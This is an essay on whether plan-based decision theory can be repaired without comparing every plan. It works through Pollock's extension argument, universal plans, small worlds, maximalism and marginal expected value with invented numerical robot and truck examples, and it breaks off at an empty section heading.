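# Can a decision theory that chooses plans be repaired without comparing every plan?

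## Why decision theory turned from acts to plans, and what went wrong

Decision theory is the study of how an agent should choose when it is unsure what its choice will lead to. Frank Ramsey, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, Leonard Savage and Richard Jeffrey gave the subject its modern form between the 1920s and the 1960s, and economists, statisticians, philosophers and computer scientists have used it since. Their formulations look very different, but in all of them the agent should list the acts open to it, assign each a number for how well it will turn out on average, and pick one with the highest number.

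From about 1990, artificial intelligence researchers who wrote planning programs (programs that string acts together to reach a goal) applied this prescription to whole plans instead of single acts. They seem to have assumed that the older theory justified this. The philosopher John Pollock disagreed in *Against Optimality*. He worked at the University of Arizona on OSCAR, a project to build a reasoning agent, and wanted a theory that could guide something like a planetary rover. He accepted that agents must choose plans, but he held that the borrowed rule approves almost no plan and that the natural way to repair it requires more computation than any real agent can do.

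### Expected value, acts and plans

Decision theorists call the number attached to each act its expected value: the sum of the values of the act's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability if the agent performs the act. In symbols,

EV(A) = Σ U(O) × prob(O/A)

where A is the act, U(O) is the value of an outcome O, and prob(O/A) is the probability of that outcome given the act. The sum runs over a set of outcomes that exclude one another and together cover every possibility.

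One of Pollock's cases illustrates the formula. An agent with a one-ton truck wants to move a ton of gold and a ton of silver to another town. Pollock gives no figures, so I use made-up ones. Delivering the gold is worth 50, delivering the silver is worth 40, and each trip costs 5. Both loads fit into the truck at once, but there is a 0.3 chance that the weight will break the springs, which would cost 60 to repair. If the springs hold on a joint trip, the agent gains 50 + 40 − 5 = 85. If they break, it gains 85 − 60 = 25. The expected value of the joint trip is therefore 0.7 × 85 + 0.3 × 25 = 67.

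When an agent compares several acts, it may be able to perform more than one of them, and that possibility would affect the expected value of each. Pollock (2003), in *The Logical Foundations of Decision-Theoretic Planning in Autonomous Agents*, excludes this possibility by stipulating that the expected value of an act is the value of performing it and none of the listed alternatives. For example, the expected value of hauling the gold is the value of hauling the gold and leaving the silver where it is.

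An act is a single thing the agent does, such as driving one load across. A plan is a group of acts that the agent chooses as a unit. The acts may come in a set order, and some may depend on what the agent observes along the way. For example, an agent might plan to drive the gold over, come back, and take the silver only if the road is still open. Nearly all plans that people make are local plans, which serve one or a few goals and leave the rest of the agent's life unplanned. A universal plan contains an instruction for every situation the agent could meet for the rest of its existence. Researchers usually call such a plan a policy when the list of possible situations is fixed in advance.

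### Why single acts are the wrong unit

Pollock has two reasons for moving from acts to plans. One is that acts interfere with each other. His example is a robot delivery vehicle with a low battery, a package to deliver, and two decisions to make at about the same time: whether to deliver before or after recharging, and which recharging station to use. Considered without regard to the station, recharging first looks better because the battery is low. Considered without regard to the order, the station across town looks better because it is cheaper. But the robot has other work in that part of town which would keep it there all afternoon, so if it recharges there first the package arrives late. (In the 2003 paper Pollock makes the same point with a hungry man, a bank and a distant restaurant.)

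Some invented figures make the trouble exact. Let the four combinations have these expected values:

| | Cheap station across town | Expensive station nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Recharge, then deliver | 12 | 18 |
| Deliver, then recharge | 17 | 4 |

Suppose the robot makes each decision separately and assumes the other is equally likely to go either way. Recharging first averages 15 and delivering first averages 10.5, so it chooses to recharge first. The cheap station averages 14.5 and the expensive one 11, so it chooses the cheap station. Together, these choices give 12, which is worse than two of the other three combinations.

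The robot could do better by settling one question first and then answering the other given that choice. If it fixes the order first, it recharges first and then picks the nearby station, for a value of 18. If it fixes the station first, it picks the cheap one and then delivers first, for a value of 17. The result therefore depends on which question the robot settles first, and the values of the acts don't determine where it should start. The robot avoids this problem if it directly compares the four plans, each of which is a combination of acts.

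The other reason is that acts cooperate, and here the gold and the silver come back. The agent has three acts to compare:

- carry both loads on one trip: 50 + 40 − 5 − 18 = 67
- carry the gold alone: 50 − 5 = 45
- carry the silver alone: 40 − 5 = 35

When the agent compares acts one at a time, the joint trip beats carrying the gold alone by 22 points. But if there is time for two trips, the agent can carry the gold on one and the silver on the other, for a total of 45 + 35 = 80. It should do that, so carrying the gold alone is rational because it is part of the plan worth 80.

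The problem arises for a range of values of d, the expected damage to the springs. The joint trip is worth 85 − d, two trips are worth 80, and the better of the single loads is worth 45. When d is between 5 and 40, comparing acts favours the joint trip, but comparing plans favours two trips. When d is below 5, the joint trip is best because the expected damage is less than the value of the fuel and time needed for a second journey.

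A defender of the older theory might answer that acts in isolation have no definite expected value, because so much depends on what else the agent does. Pollock is content with either reading, because a theory that ranks acts by expected value cannot apply to these cases if isolated acts have no definite value, and recommends the wrong act if they do. Adam Morton, reviewing Pollock's book *Thinking about Acting*, makes the general point that the value of doing A usually differs a good deal from the value of doing A and B, so anyone evaluating A must first decide which Bs to include.

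A better defence is to count what the agent will do next as part of the value of what it does now. Carrying the gold alone is then worth 80 to an agent that will come back for the silver. This may well preserve acts as the objects of choice, but counting later acts means accepting Pollock's main observation, that an act's merit depends on the other acts that accompany it.

The two ways of choosing lead to different choices about the gold, so a theory of plans cannot just be an application of the theory of acts. Pollock concludes that if the plan-based theory is true, the classical one is false. Anyone who wants to choose plans by expected value therefore has to defend that rule on its own merits.

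### The simple rule, and what counts as a competitor

The obvious change is to replace "act" with "plan" throughout the old theory. Pollock calls the result simple plan-based decision theory, under which an agent may adopt a plan if and only if no competing plan has a higher expected value.

Competitors are plans that the agent should choose between. Most plans are not competitors, so someone who plans to mend a fence and phone a sister does not have to find out which is better. Pollock says that two plans compete strongly if carrying out one makes it impossible to carry out the other, and weakly if merging them gives a plan with a lower expected value than at least one of them has alone.

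Strong competition is too narrow for ordinary purposes. Suppose an office robot is told to copy a document and deliver the copy to either of two offices. The two delivery plans do not compete strongly, because the robot could deliver to both offices, but nobody wants it to. Suppose a delivery is worth 12, minus 2 for going to office 1 and minus 4 for going to office 2. Going to office 1 gives 10, going to office 2 gives 8, and going to both gives 12 − 2 − 4 = 6, because the second copy adds no value. Since 6 is lower than 10, the two plans compete weakly, which is the result one would want.

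In the older theory, the agent picks the best option from a set of mutually exclusive alternatives. Weak competition does not sort plans into such sets, however, because it is not transitive. One plan may compete with a second, and the second with a third, while the first and third do not compete. In Pollock's example, custom calls for something borrowed and something blue at a wedding, but two borrowed things or two blue things would be a mistake. Suppose the options are a borrowed handkerchief, a garter that is both borrowed and blue, and a blue ribbon. The garter competes with the handkerchief, since both are borrowed, and with the ribbon, since both are blue. But the handkerchief and the ribbon do not compete, and together they satisfy the custom.

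So "pick the best of the alternatives" makes no sense here, because the plans that compete with the garter do not compete with each other, and it may be right to adopt several of them. Suppose the handkerchief and the ribbon are worth 3 each and the garter 5. The garter has a higher expected value than either one, but together they are worth 6. As with the gold and the silver, the agent should adopt both plans, even though it would reject each one if it considered that plan alone. The rule therefore has to be stated in terms of each plan and its own competitors, not the best member of a set.

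With that adjustment, the rule handles every case so far. It ranks two trips above the joint trip, the pair above the garter, and office 1 above office 2. But it runs into trouble when the agent has more than one thing to do in its life.

### The extension argument

An agent in a changing environment cannot plan everything at once. Pollock gives the example of a planetary rover that learns sand of a certain colour is loose and bogs down its wheels, so routes that were acceptable before no longer are. Later it detects a sandstorm and acquires a new goal, to find shelter. It cannot redo all its earlier planning each time something like this happens. It has to work with many small plans, made at different times for different purposes, so a rule for choosing plans must be able to approve these local plans one by one.

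The simple rule fails to do this. Pollock's extension argument for that claim uses only the office robot example. The figures already given still hold, but the robot can now also recharge its battery, which is worth a net 5 and doesn't affect the document.

Going to office 1 gives 10 and going to office 2 gives 8. The two plans compete, so the rule excludes going to office 2. This comparison alone does not show that the robot may go to office 1, because the rule requires that no competing plan be better, and going to office 2 is only one of the competitors.

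Adding the recharge to the losing plan changes the result. Delivering to office 2 and then recharging gives 8 + 5 = 13, which is more than the 10 for delivering to office 1. The rule can exclude office 1 on this ground only if the two plans still compete. The merged plan, delivering to both offices and recharging, gives 6 + 5 = 11. That is less than 13, so the two plans do compete, and the robot may not adopt the plan of delivering to office 1.

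The rule also excludes the enlarged plan, which is worth 13, because it competes with the plan to deliver to office 1 and recharge, which is worth 15. Merging the two plans again gives both deliveries and one recharge, worth 11. The robot can then enlarge the office 2 plan once more, for example by adding a refill of the paper trays, worth a net 4.

| Plan | Expected value | Competitor it excludes | Value of the two merged |
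|---|---|---|---|
| Office 1 | 10 | Office 2 (8) | 6 |
| Office 2, recharge | 13 | Office 1 (10) | 11 |
| Office 1, recharge | 15 | Office 2, recharge (13) | 11 |
| Office 2, recharge, refill trays | 17 | Office 1, recharge (15) | 15 |
| Office 1, recharge, refill trays | 19 | Office 2, recharge, refill trays (17) | 15 |

In every row, the merged plan has a lower expected value than the plan in the first column, so the competition is real. Merging adds a second delivery that is worth nothing, and the robot's walk to make it lowers the expected value.

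In general, suppose P1 and P2 compete, and P1 has the higher expected value. Suppose also that a plan P3, for some unrelated goal, has an expected value greater than the gap between them. If P2 and P3 do not interfere with each other, P2 + P3 has a higher expected value than P1. If adding P1 to P2 + P3 would still be a waste, P2 + P3 also competes with P1, and the rule excludes P1. In the office example the gap is 2, so any errand worth more than 2 can serve as P3. An agent with much to do will almost always have such an errand. If a suitable P3 can always be found, no local plan is best, and under the simple rule the agent may adopt no plan at all.

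Tightening the definition of weak competition by changing the words "at least one" does not solve the problem. Suppose two plans competed only when merging them gave less than each plan alone. The recharge would then no longer make office 2 a competitor of office 1, because the merged plan in the second row of the table is worth 11, which is lower than 13 but higher than 10. A smaller errand, worth 3, would still make it one, because office 2 with the errand gives 11 and the merged plan gives 9, which is lower than both 11 and 10. Requiring strong competition does not help either. If the copier has one sheet of paper left, the robot cannot deliver to both offices, but office 2 with a recharge still gives 13 against 10 for office 1.

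A more natural objection is that delivering a document and recharging a battery are two unrelated plans, and the agent should not have to compare its options with a combination of them. Pollock replies that the two-trip plan for the truck also combines two plans with different goals, one for the gold and one for the silver. If the agent may not consider combined plans, it has to go back to comparing 67 with 45 and 35 separately, and it will overload the truck. This reply works against a blanket ban on combining plans. However, the joint trip is a rival to both halves of the two-trip plan, while no option in the choice between offices is a rival to recharging. A narrower restriction might still work if this difference can be turned into a rule.

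Another objection comes from a branch of AI planning that uses Markov decision processes. These models list the possible states, the acts that move the agent between states with known probabilities, and a value for each step. In such a model a best policy exists and standard methods can compute it, so the extension argument does not seem to apply. Pollock replies that whether it applies depends on what the model covers. If the model covers the whole world for all time, the policy is a universal plan and has the difficulties of such plans. If it covers only a small part of the world, someone has chosen where that part ends, and a model of a larger part may have a different best policy.

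The truck example illustrates his reply. If the agent considers only the gold and the silver, the best plan is to make two trips, which is worth 80. But suppose the model also includes a third job, worth a net 20, that would take up the time of the second trip. The best plan is then to haul both loads together and do the job, which is worth 67 + 20 = 87. This plan doesn't contain the best plan for the smaller problem. The computation is correct for each model, but the agent still doesn't know which model to use.

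The sequence of ever larger plans need not be infinite. Suppose recharging is the only other useful thing the robot could do. Then the rule approves delivering to office 1 and recharging, worth 15, because no competing plan is better. But it still forbids the robot to adopt the delivery to office 1 by itself, because of the competitor worth 13. So the robot cannot settle the delivery now and think about its battery later, even though going to office 1 is right on any view. The simple rule approves a delivery only as part of a plan that includes everything else worth doing. Such a plan must cover the agent's whole future, and if new errands keep turning up, the agent never reaches one.

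### Comparing only universal plans

The extension argument does not apply to universal plans, because it depends on adding something to a plan, and a universal plan already contains an instruction for every situation until the end of the agent's existence. Any two universal plans differ in at least one instruction, so the agent cannot follow both completely. All universal plans therefore compete strongly with each other, which removes both the wedding problem and the office problem. If the situations and acts are finite in number, so are the universal plans, and at least one of them has the highest expected value. The simple rule then works as its designers intended. An agent would adopt the best universal plan, or one of the best if several tie, and each act would be rational because that plan contains it.

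In the office example, this gives the sensible result. Whatever else the robot does, changing a universal plan so that it goes to office 1 today instead of office 2 usually gives a gain of 2. The errands that caused the trouble are the same in both plans, so they cancel out.

The drawback is that somebody has to compare universal plans. Savage considered the idea in *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) and did not think people could live by it. *The Axiomatic Fallacy Fallacy* (2020), an essay by his son, recalls that he used the proverb "Look before you leap" for planning everything in advance and "You can cross that bridge when you come to it" for the opposing view. Savage thought that following the first proverb without limit would be beyond human power even for a picnic or a game of chess. Binmore (2017) adds in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory* that Savage called it "preposterous"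 to apply his theory outside a small world, meaning a decision problem that the agent can survey in advance.

Pollock illustrates the difficulty with an agent that can register only 300 features of its situation, far fewer than human beings take into account. If each feature is either present or absent, independently of the others, the agent can distinguish 2^300 situations, or about 10^90. A universal plan needs an instruction for each one. By a common estimate, the universe contains 10^78 elementary particles, so the plan would need about a trillion instructions for every particle.

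The number of plans to compare is far larger than the length of any one plan. Matthew Ginsberg's *Universal Planning* (1989) defines a universal plan as any function from the set of possible situations to the set of basic acts, and counts how many there are. With n independent on-off sensors, there are 2^n situations. If the agent makes just one yes-or-no decision in each, there are 2^(2^n) universal plans. Three sensors give 8 situations and 256 plans. Ten sensors give 1,024 situations and roughly 10^308 plans.

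A plan need not be written out line by line. Real environments have patterns, so a short rule such as "if the battery is below a tenth, recharge" can cover an enormous number of situations. Ginsberg allows for such rules by asking how large a circuit of simple logic gates the agent would need to store its plan. There are vastly more universal plans than small circuits, so for most plans the number of gates must still grow roughly as 2^n. This holds even when the circuit only has to indicate whether the agent should act at all.

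The result concerns the average plan, and the plans that matter might be regular enough to describe briefly. Ginsberg challenges this possibility but does not disprove it. He points out that any plan can be made short if the sensors are clever enough. If a sensor lights up whenever the agent ought to take a certain act, the rest of the plan is trivial, but all the planning has to be built into the sensor. He also doubts that good behaviour is regular enough to describe briefly. In one of his examples, someone is trying to stack two blocks while a baby keeps moving the first. After a couple of rounds, a sensible person tries something new, such as carrying both blocks at once or shutting the baby in the bathroom, and which of these is wise depends on many details. Pollock grants that some worlds allow general descriptions of what to do, but he calls it "preposterous" to suppose that this would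 let a real agent find a universal plan for the real world.

The counting arguments show that no agent can store or examine universal plans one at a time. They do not quite show that an agent can never find a best plan, since there may be ways to recognise one without going through the rest. Pollock describes a puzzle with 300 blocks, some of them greasy, that has far more possible states than his 300-feature agent has. Everyone he tried it on solved it quickly, because they considered only the situations that their own plan could lead to. He takes the puzzle as a further reason to look for local plans, but it also shows that choosing a plan can be easy even when there are very many of them.

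Ginsberg objects only to the demand to have an answer ready for everything, but the rescue of the simple rule depends on that demand. He does not argue that it is impractical to plan for all reasonably likely contingencies, or even for the vaguely likely ones.

Pollock set out to explain how a real agent should decide what to do. He argues that a theory that requires the impossible of an agent cannot correctly answer that question, so he rejects the view that rationality requires the best universal plan and that agents who cannot find it are to that extent irrational. Theories of rationality often describe ideal agents with unlimited memory and computing power, but Pollock finds it hard to see what such a theory would be good for. He starts from the same place in his later book, *Thinking about Acting*, where his question is "What should I do given that I am who I am".

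This reply succeeds against anyone who offers the best universal plan as an instruction to follow. It is weaker against someone who offers the plan only as a measure of how well an agent has done, just as a perfect game of chess can serve as a measure for players who will never play one. Even on that view, however, an agent that has to act this afternoon needs a rule that the measure does not provide.

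Morton suggests that an agent that builds its limitations into its procedures may face more complications than an idealised one. On Pollock's approach, he observes, a traveller choosing a paperback at an airport would have to see each purchase as part of a structured plan and then compare those plans against an outline for a large part of life. He acknowledges that Pollock argues at each stage that the burden is manageable. The worry applies to any proposal that replaces acts with plans, because widening the unit of choice gives the agent more to compare.

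### No best plan, or no way to find it

Two objections to the simple rule have now come up, and a repair that answers one may not answer the other. Pollock's main objection is that there may be no best plan. A plan can only be best relative to a set of alternatives, and for local plans he sees no way to choose the set so that it will normally have a best member. His secondary objection is that even when a best plan exists, a real agent cannot be expected to find it.

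The office robot can do every calculation quickly, but it has no best plan because every plan has a better competitor. A faster processor would not change that. In chess, a best plan exists but is out of reach. The rules allow finitely many positions, and a game must end if the players have to accept a draw after enough repetitions or idle moves. There is therefore a best complete strategy, or universal plan, against an opponent whose habits are known, but nobody can write it down.

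The two complaints call for different repairs. If there is no best plan, more computing power will not help, and a repair has to change the rule, either by restricting the competing plans to a set that has a best member or by no longer requiring that an adopted plan be best. If a best plan exists but cannot be found, a repair may keep the rule and look for a faster way to get the answer, or replace the rule with something the agent can carry out. Universal plans show that solving the first problem can create the second, since they restore a best plan (for finitely many situations and acts) that no one can find. Pollock's own proposal, locally global planning, responds to both complaints by having the agent keep improving the collection of plans it already has instead of searching for a best plan.

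Pollock accepts that the simple rule works in some settings. The designer of a mail-delivery robot can define the planning problem in advance, and may be able to ensure that plans for different goals do not affect each other, or that the robot's tasks are so few and brief that complete plans are short enough to compare. A best plan then exists, the robot can find it, and he agrees that it should. He calls these toy problems, though he concedes that some are very hard and that solving them has produced useful applications. He rejects the assumption that, with more effort, the same method will work for an agent whose only planning domain is the whole world.

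## Limiting competitors by goal, scope or time

The extension argument works because nothing limits what an agent may add to a losing plan. An obvious remedy is to keep the simple rule but restrict which plans it compares, so that delivering to office 2 competes with delivering to office 1, but delivering to office 2 and recharging does not. In *Plans And Decisions*, Pollock (2005) argues that rational choice does not aim at finding the best plan, however "best" is defined. His claim covers every possible restriction, but his examples deal with only a few.

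### Plans for the same goal

Planning programs usually start from a goal, so a natural restriction is that plans compete only if they serve the same goal. This has to mean exactly the same goals. If one shared goal were enough, delivering to office 2 and recharging would still compete with delivering to office 1. Because recharging serves an extra goal, the strict rule excludes that larger plan, and office 1 then beats office 2 by 10 to 8.

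The strict reading also handles the truck example. The joint trip and the two separate trips together serve the same two goals, moving the gold and moving the silver, so they compete, and the separate trips win by 80 to 67. In the same way, the handkerchief and the ribbon together beat the garter by 6 to 5.

The restriction fails when the agent has to choose between goals. Suppose the office robot has time for one more job today. It can carry medicine to the first-aid room, worth 50, or dust some shelves, worth 3. Each plan is the best for its goal, so the rule permits both and gives the robot no reason to prefer the medicine. We could also count plans as competitors when the agent cannot carry out both, but then the extension argument applies again, as the case of the copier with one sheet of paper showed.

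The verdicts also depend on how the goals are described. Pollock treats goals simply as valuable states of affairs, and a single plan may bring about many of them. Suppose the robot passes a letterbox on its way to office 2 and can post a letter there. If posting the letter counts as a further goal, the two deliveries no longer compete, and the robot may adopt both. The designer of a mail-delivery robot can settle such questions by writing out the goals beforehand, but the designer of a planetary rover cannot, because the rover acquires new goals as it travels.

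### Banning unrelated combinations

Another restriction forbids the agent from combining unrelated plans when it looks for competitors. A blanket ban fails because it also rules out the two-trip plan, as Pollock replies. A narrower rule could let the agent combine two plans only if a third plan competes with both.

This ban gives the right answer in the earlier cases. The joint trip links the gold to the silver, and the garter links the handkerchief to the ribbon. Nothing has yet linked recharging to delivering to office 2, so the combination worth 13 cannot rule out office 1.

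Unfortunately, links are easy to find. Suppose the robot could also spend the whole day at a depot for an overhaul, worth 9. It could do nothing else that day, so the overhaul competes with both delivering to office 2 and recharging. The robot may now combine those two plans, and the combination, worth 13, rules out delivering to office 1, worth 10, as before. The robot should not choose the overhaul, since delivering to office 1 and recharging are worth 15 together, but having the option changes whether it may adopt the delivery to office 1. Nearly every agent has some option that would use up all its time, money or fuel, and such an option competes with everything else the agent might do.

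Requiring the linking plan to be better than each plan it links, as the joint trip is better than either single load, makes matters worse. The overhaul, worth 9, is better than office 2 (8) and recharging (5), so the robot may combine those two. But the overhaul is worse than office 1 (10), so the robot may not combine office 1 with recharging. With that plan, worth 15, excluded from the comparison, the plan worth 13 has no better competitor, and the robot goes to the wrong office.

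The narrower ban therefore deals with Pollock's reply but does not avoid his conclusion. It works only if the agent's errands fall into separate groups that share no rivals.

### Plans that cover the same time

Delivering a document and recharging takes longer than only delivering a document, so some of the extra value may reflect the extra time. Comparing only plans of equal length would remove that effect, but an agent can often add something without taking longer. If the robot can send a message, worth 3, while it walks to office 2, that plan is worth 11 and excludes office 1, as the recharge did.

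In its strongest form, the restriction therefore requires each plan to include everything the agent will do during the period. Such plans are universal plans for a short time, so the extension argument does not apply to them. If the period is short and the possible acts are few, the agent can also find the best plan.

The difficulty is choosing the period. In the example of the truck and the third job worth 20, suppose each trip and the job take an hour.

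| Hours planned | Best plan | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Both loads together | 67 |
| 2 | Both loads together, and the job | 87 |
| 3 | Gold, silver and the job, separately | 100 |

An agent that plans one or two hours ahead will load both metals at once, but one that plans three hours ahead will not. Three hours is not always enough, because each further job worth 20 adds an hour to the period needed. Making a second trip instead of a joint one gains 13 but takes an extra hour, so it is worthwhile if the agent has nothing else to do in that hour, but not if a job worth 20 is waiting. The right period therefore depends on how much other work there is, which limiting the period was meant to let the agent ignore.

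Short periods also distort the robot's choices near the end. If the robot plans only until noon, it has no reason to recharge at 11:50, because recharging uses time before noon and helps only afterwards. The designer can correct this by assigning a value to the robot's state at the end of the period. But that value depends on what the robot will do later, so the designer still has to estimate what happens after the period ends.

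### Small worlds

Savage faced a similar problem about where a decision ends. In *The Foundations of Statistics* he distinguishes the grand world, which contains everything that might matter to a person, from the small worlds people use to make particular decisions. In a small world, people group many detailed states together and treat as final outcomes what are, in the grand world, acts with uncertain results. In one of his examples, Jones can buy a sedan, buy a convertible, or keep his money. In a small world he would treat each option as a certain enjoyment, even though how much he will enjoy the convertible depends on whether he gets a long holiday somewhere warm, and he would regret buying either car if he soon ran short of money.

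Savage accepted a small world only if, roughly, the choice made in it would survive enlargement. If Jones replaced each simple outcome with the uncertain act it stands for, and each broad state with the detailed states inside it, his probabilities should still agree and he should rank his options in the same order. Savage could not give a general rule for selecting small worlds that meet this condition, and he thought the selection might always be a matter of judgment and experience.

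In the office example, "deliver to office 1" would stand for delivering there and then doing whatever the robot does next. If the later errands are worth the same after either delivery, they don't affect the comparison, and office 1 still ranks higher. This equality holds in what Pollock calls small worlds, where an agent can make each decision entirely independently of the others. In other worlds, the agent may have to examine what it left out to know whether leaving it out was safe.

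Reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error which acts earn reward, has an example of a small-world choice that fails the test. In hierarchical reinforcement learning, the designer divides a task into subtasks and the program learns a policy for each. Thomas Dietterich's *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with the MAXQ Value Function Decomposition* (2000) distinguishes two standards for the combined policy. It is recursively optimal if the policy for each subtask is best for that subtask, given the policies for the subtasks below it. It is hierarchically optimal if it does as well as any policy that keeps to the designer's division into subtasks.

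The two standards can give different results when a robot has to leave a room with two doors and reach a goal in the next room. If leaving the room is considered alone, the nearest door is best, but that door may be far from the goal. Suppose the near door is 3 steps away with the goal 10 steps beyond it, and the far door is 5 steps away with the goal 4 steps beyond it. A robot that takes the near door and then the shortest path to the goal solves each subtask as well as possible, but its whole journey takes 13 steps instead of 9.

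Dietterich had a good reason to settle for recursive optimality. If the best way to leave the room does not depend on what comes next, the program can learn it once and use it for every errand. His method also lets the designer add an artificial reward for ending a subtask in a convenient state, such as standing at the far door. This fixes the example, but the designer has to know which door is convenient, which may change from one errand to the next.

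### Maximal options

Another approach compares only options that leave nothing out, and then approves smaller plans because they belong to the best of these. Moral philosophers developed this idea in response to a puzzle about act consequentialism, the view that an act is permissible if and only if no alternative has better consequences. Lars Bergström and Hector-Neri Castañeda noticed in the 1960s that some acts are versions of others. For example, opening a bag of cookies and eating just one is a version of opening the bag. Suppose that eating just one would be best, but that if you opened the bag you would eat them all and be sick. The theory then implies that you should open the bag and eat one, and also that you should not open the bag.

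Johan Gustafsson, in *Combinative consequentialism and the problem of act versions*, describes a standard response, which is to apply the theory only within certain sets of relevant alternatives. It is hard to say which sets are relevant. Castañeda (1972) complained that one opponent had given no sufficient condition for a relevant set, and Bykvist (2002), in *Alternative actions and the spirit of consequentialism*, was still disputing with Erik Carlson how to understand alternatives. This difficulty closely resembles Pollock's main objection to the simple rule, that nobody can say which plans an agent should compare.

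Portmore (2016), in *Maximalism vs. Omnism about Permissibility*, shows that the puzzle arises from three claims:

- When only consequences are at stake, an act is permissible if and only if it has the best consequences.
- If an act is permissible, so is anything the agent must do in order to perform it.
- An act with the best consequences may require another act that does not have the best consequences.

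Together, these claims imply a contradiction. Eating just one cookie is permissible by the first claim, so opening the bag is permissible by the second. But opening the bag does not have the best consequences, so by the first claim it is not permissible. Portmore finds the second and third claims very hard to deny and revises the first.

His revision is maximalism, which he traces to Holly Goldman's 1978 work. An option is maximal if no other option requires it, apart from options that are equivalent in every respect that matters. Opening the bag is not maximal, because the option of opening it and eating one cookie requires it. Maximalists apply the test of best consequences only to maximal options. They count any other option as permissible if and only if a permissible maximal option requires it.

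Portmore supports this with the case of a doctor who has two drugs. Together they will cure the patient, but either one alone will kill him. The doctor bears a grudge and will in fact give only one. Each injection would therefore have terrible consequences, yet each is permissible, and the only plausible reason is that she may give both. Campbell Brown states the general point in *Maximalism and the structure of acts* (2017). If an act is permissible, then plausibly so is every act it implies. But an act with the best consequences may imply acts that lack them, so maximalists equate being permissible with having the best consequences only for maximal acts.

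Maximalism removes one odd result of the simple rule, which did not let the robot adopt the delivery to office 1 by itself, even when recharging was its only other errand. Maximalism permits that delivery because the best complete plan includes it, and rules out delivering to office 2 because no best complete plan includes that. The robot can therefore choose the delivery now and decide about recharging later.

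However, an agent cannot freely combine parts of different best plans. In the earlier example, the delivery vehicle could recharge first at the nearby station, for a value of 18, or deliver first and recharge across town, for 17. If the second plan were also worth 18, both would be best. Maximalism would then permit recharging first and permit using the station across town, but doing both is worth only 12. An agent that works from a list of permitted acts must also record which best plan each act came from.

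The agent may also fail to carry out the rest of the plan. Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter (1986) describe Professor Procrastinate, who is invited to review a book. It would be best for him to accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would never write it, which would be worse than declining. Maximalism seems to let him accept because accepting is part of the best course of action. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Actualism and Possibilism in Ethics* describes the underlying dispute as being over whether facts about what an agent would freely do help determine what it ought to do.

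Portmore replies that the answer depends on what the professor can control now. If firmly resolving today to write the review would lead him to write it, he should accept and make that resolution. If nothing he does today would prevent the delay, then accepting and writing is not one of his options, and he should decline. This restriction is sensible for artificial agents too. If a robot reliably abandons long errands when its battery runs low, its designer should not justify the first step of an errand by a plan that the robot will not finish.

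Gustafsson raises a different objection, which Portmore restates with two boxes. You can see $1,000 in one box, but you don't know what is in the other, and it might be a large debt. After you agree to take part, you learn that the second box contains $1 if you already intended to take both boxes when you agreed, and $1,000,001 if you did not. If you take both, you get $1,001 in the first case and $1,001,001 in the second. Your outward acts are the same in both cases, so a theory that assesses only outward acts cannot rule out forming the intention too early. Portmore answers that maximal options should also include forming intentions, beliefs and desires. This deals with the objection, but it makes maximal options even larger.

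For an agent with a long future, maximal options are at least as detailed as universal plans, so the agent cannot list them all, although it could sometimes show that every best plan includes a certain act. But this requires that a best plan exists. Portmore considers someone who can think of any number, however large, and will receive that many days in heaven. Every number she could choose is worse than a larger one, and Portmore accepts that none of these choices is permissible. Pollock calls the corresponding result for plans absurd. Both views are defensible, because a moral theory may allow that a person will do wrong whatever she does, but a rule for choosing plans is useless if it leaves the agent with no plan to choose.

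### Adding errands to both plans

When the robot compares universal plans, its other errands cancel out. Perhaps a rule for local plans could do the same by letting the agent extend both the plan under test and its competitors. The next two rules were constructed for this report to test that idea.

Under the first rule, a plan passes if the agent can extend it to match every better competitor. Going to office 1 is worth 10 and a competing plan is worth 13, but the robot can add a recharge to the first plan and reach 15. The rule works well when there are few errands. If the robot can only recharge and refill the paper trays, going to office 1 and doing both is worth 19, while going to office 2 and doing both is worth 17. No extension of the office 2 plan can match 19, so that plan fails, and the rule agrees with maximalism in this case.

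This rule fails if there is always another errand worth at least 1. It then approves almost every plan, whereas the simple rule approved almost none. The robot can match any competitor's value by adding enough errands to the office 2 plan, so going to office 2 passes. The wasteful plan of delivering to both offices passes for the same reason.

The rule fails only when the total value of the possible additions has no limit, so an endless supply of errands does not cause this failure by itself. If successive errands are worth 4, 2, 1, ½ and so on, their total always stays below 8. A plan that includes going only to office 2 can then never reach 16, while one that includes going to office 1 can reach 16 with the first two errands. The rule therefore approves office 1 and rejects office 2, even though there is no best plan if the robot can always add one more errand.

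The first rule goes wrong because it gives office 2 credit for errands that the robot could do just as well after going to office 1. The second rule corrects this by adding the same errands to both plans. Office 1 then keeps its lead of 2, however many errands the robot adds.

This works only if each errand is worth the same after either delivery. Suppose the charging station is next to office 2, so that recharging is worth 4 more after a delivery there.

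| | Office 1 | Office 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery only | 10 | 8 |
| Delivery and recharge | 15 | 17 |

Adding the same errand to both plans now reverses their order. Neither delivery would pass if a plan had to win with every possible set of additions, but both would pass if it only had to win with at least one set.

A little algebra shows what has happened. Let P and Q be the two plans and R the errands added to both. Write I(P, R) for the value that the agent gains or loses because P and R affect each other, so that

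EV(P + R) = EV(P) + EV(R) + I(P, R)

and the same for Q. Subtracting one from the other gives

EV(P + R) − EV(Q + R) = [EV(P) − EV(Q)] + [I(P, R) − I(Q, R)].

The value of the errands, EV(R), no longer appears, so the agent can't make a losing plan win by adding something valuable but unrelated to it. But the interactions remain, and they reverse the order whenever they favour the weaker plan by more than the original gap. In the example, the first bracket is 10 − 8 = 2 and the second is 0 − 4 = −4, so office 1 ends up 2 behind.

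The ranking of two local plans therefore depends on the agent's other plans. Pollock reaches the same conclusion, and says one plan is better than another only relative to the plans the agent has already adopted. He compares them by marginal expected value, the difference a change makes to the expected value of the whole collection of plans.

The designer of such an agent has to specify which other plans it should hold fixed while it compares two new ones. The office robot should go to office 2 if it has already scheduled a recharge for after the delivery, and to office 1 otherwise. The designer also has to give the agent a way to detect interactions between plans, such as a record of where each plan leaves the robot and how much time and battery power it uses.

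The robot has to forecast errands it has not yet planned. If the probability that it will need to recharge after the delivery is p, the expected advantage of office 1 is 2(1 − p) − 2p, or 2 − 4p. The robot should choose office 1 if p is below one half and office 2 if p is above one half. If it learns on the way that the charging station is out of order, it should compare the two offices again.

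## Comparing only the plans an agent has in view

The restrictions so far depend on features of the plans themselves, such as the goals they serve or the time they cover. A designer can also limit which plans are compared based on the agent's state of mind. An agent that has thought of four plans has only those four to compare, and an agent that has already adopted a plan can ignore most options that conflict with it.

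### Salient options

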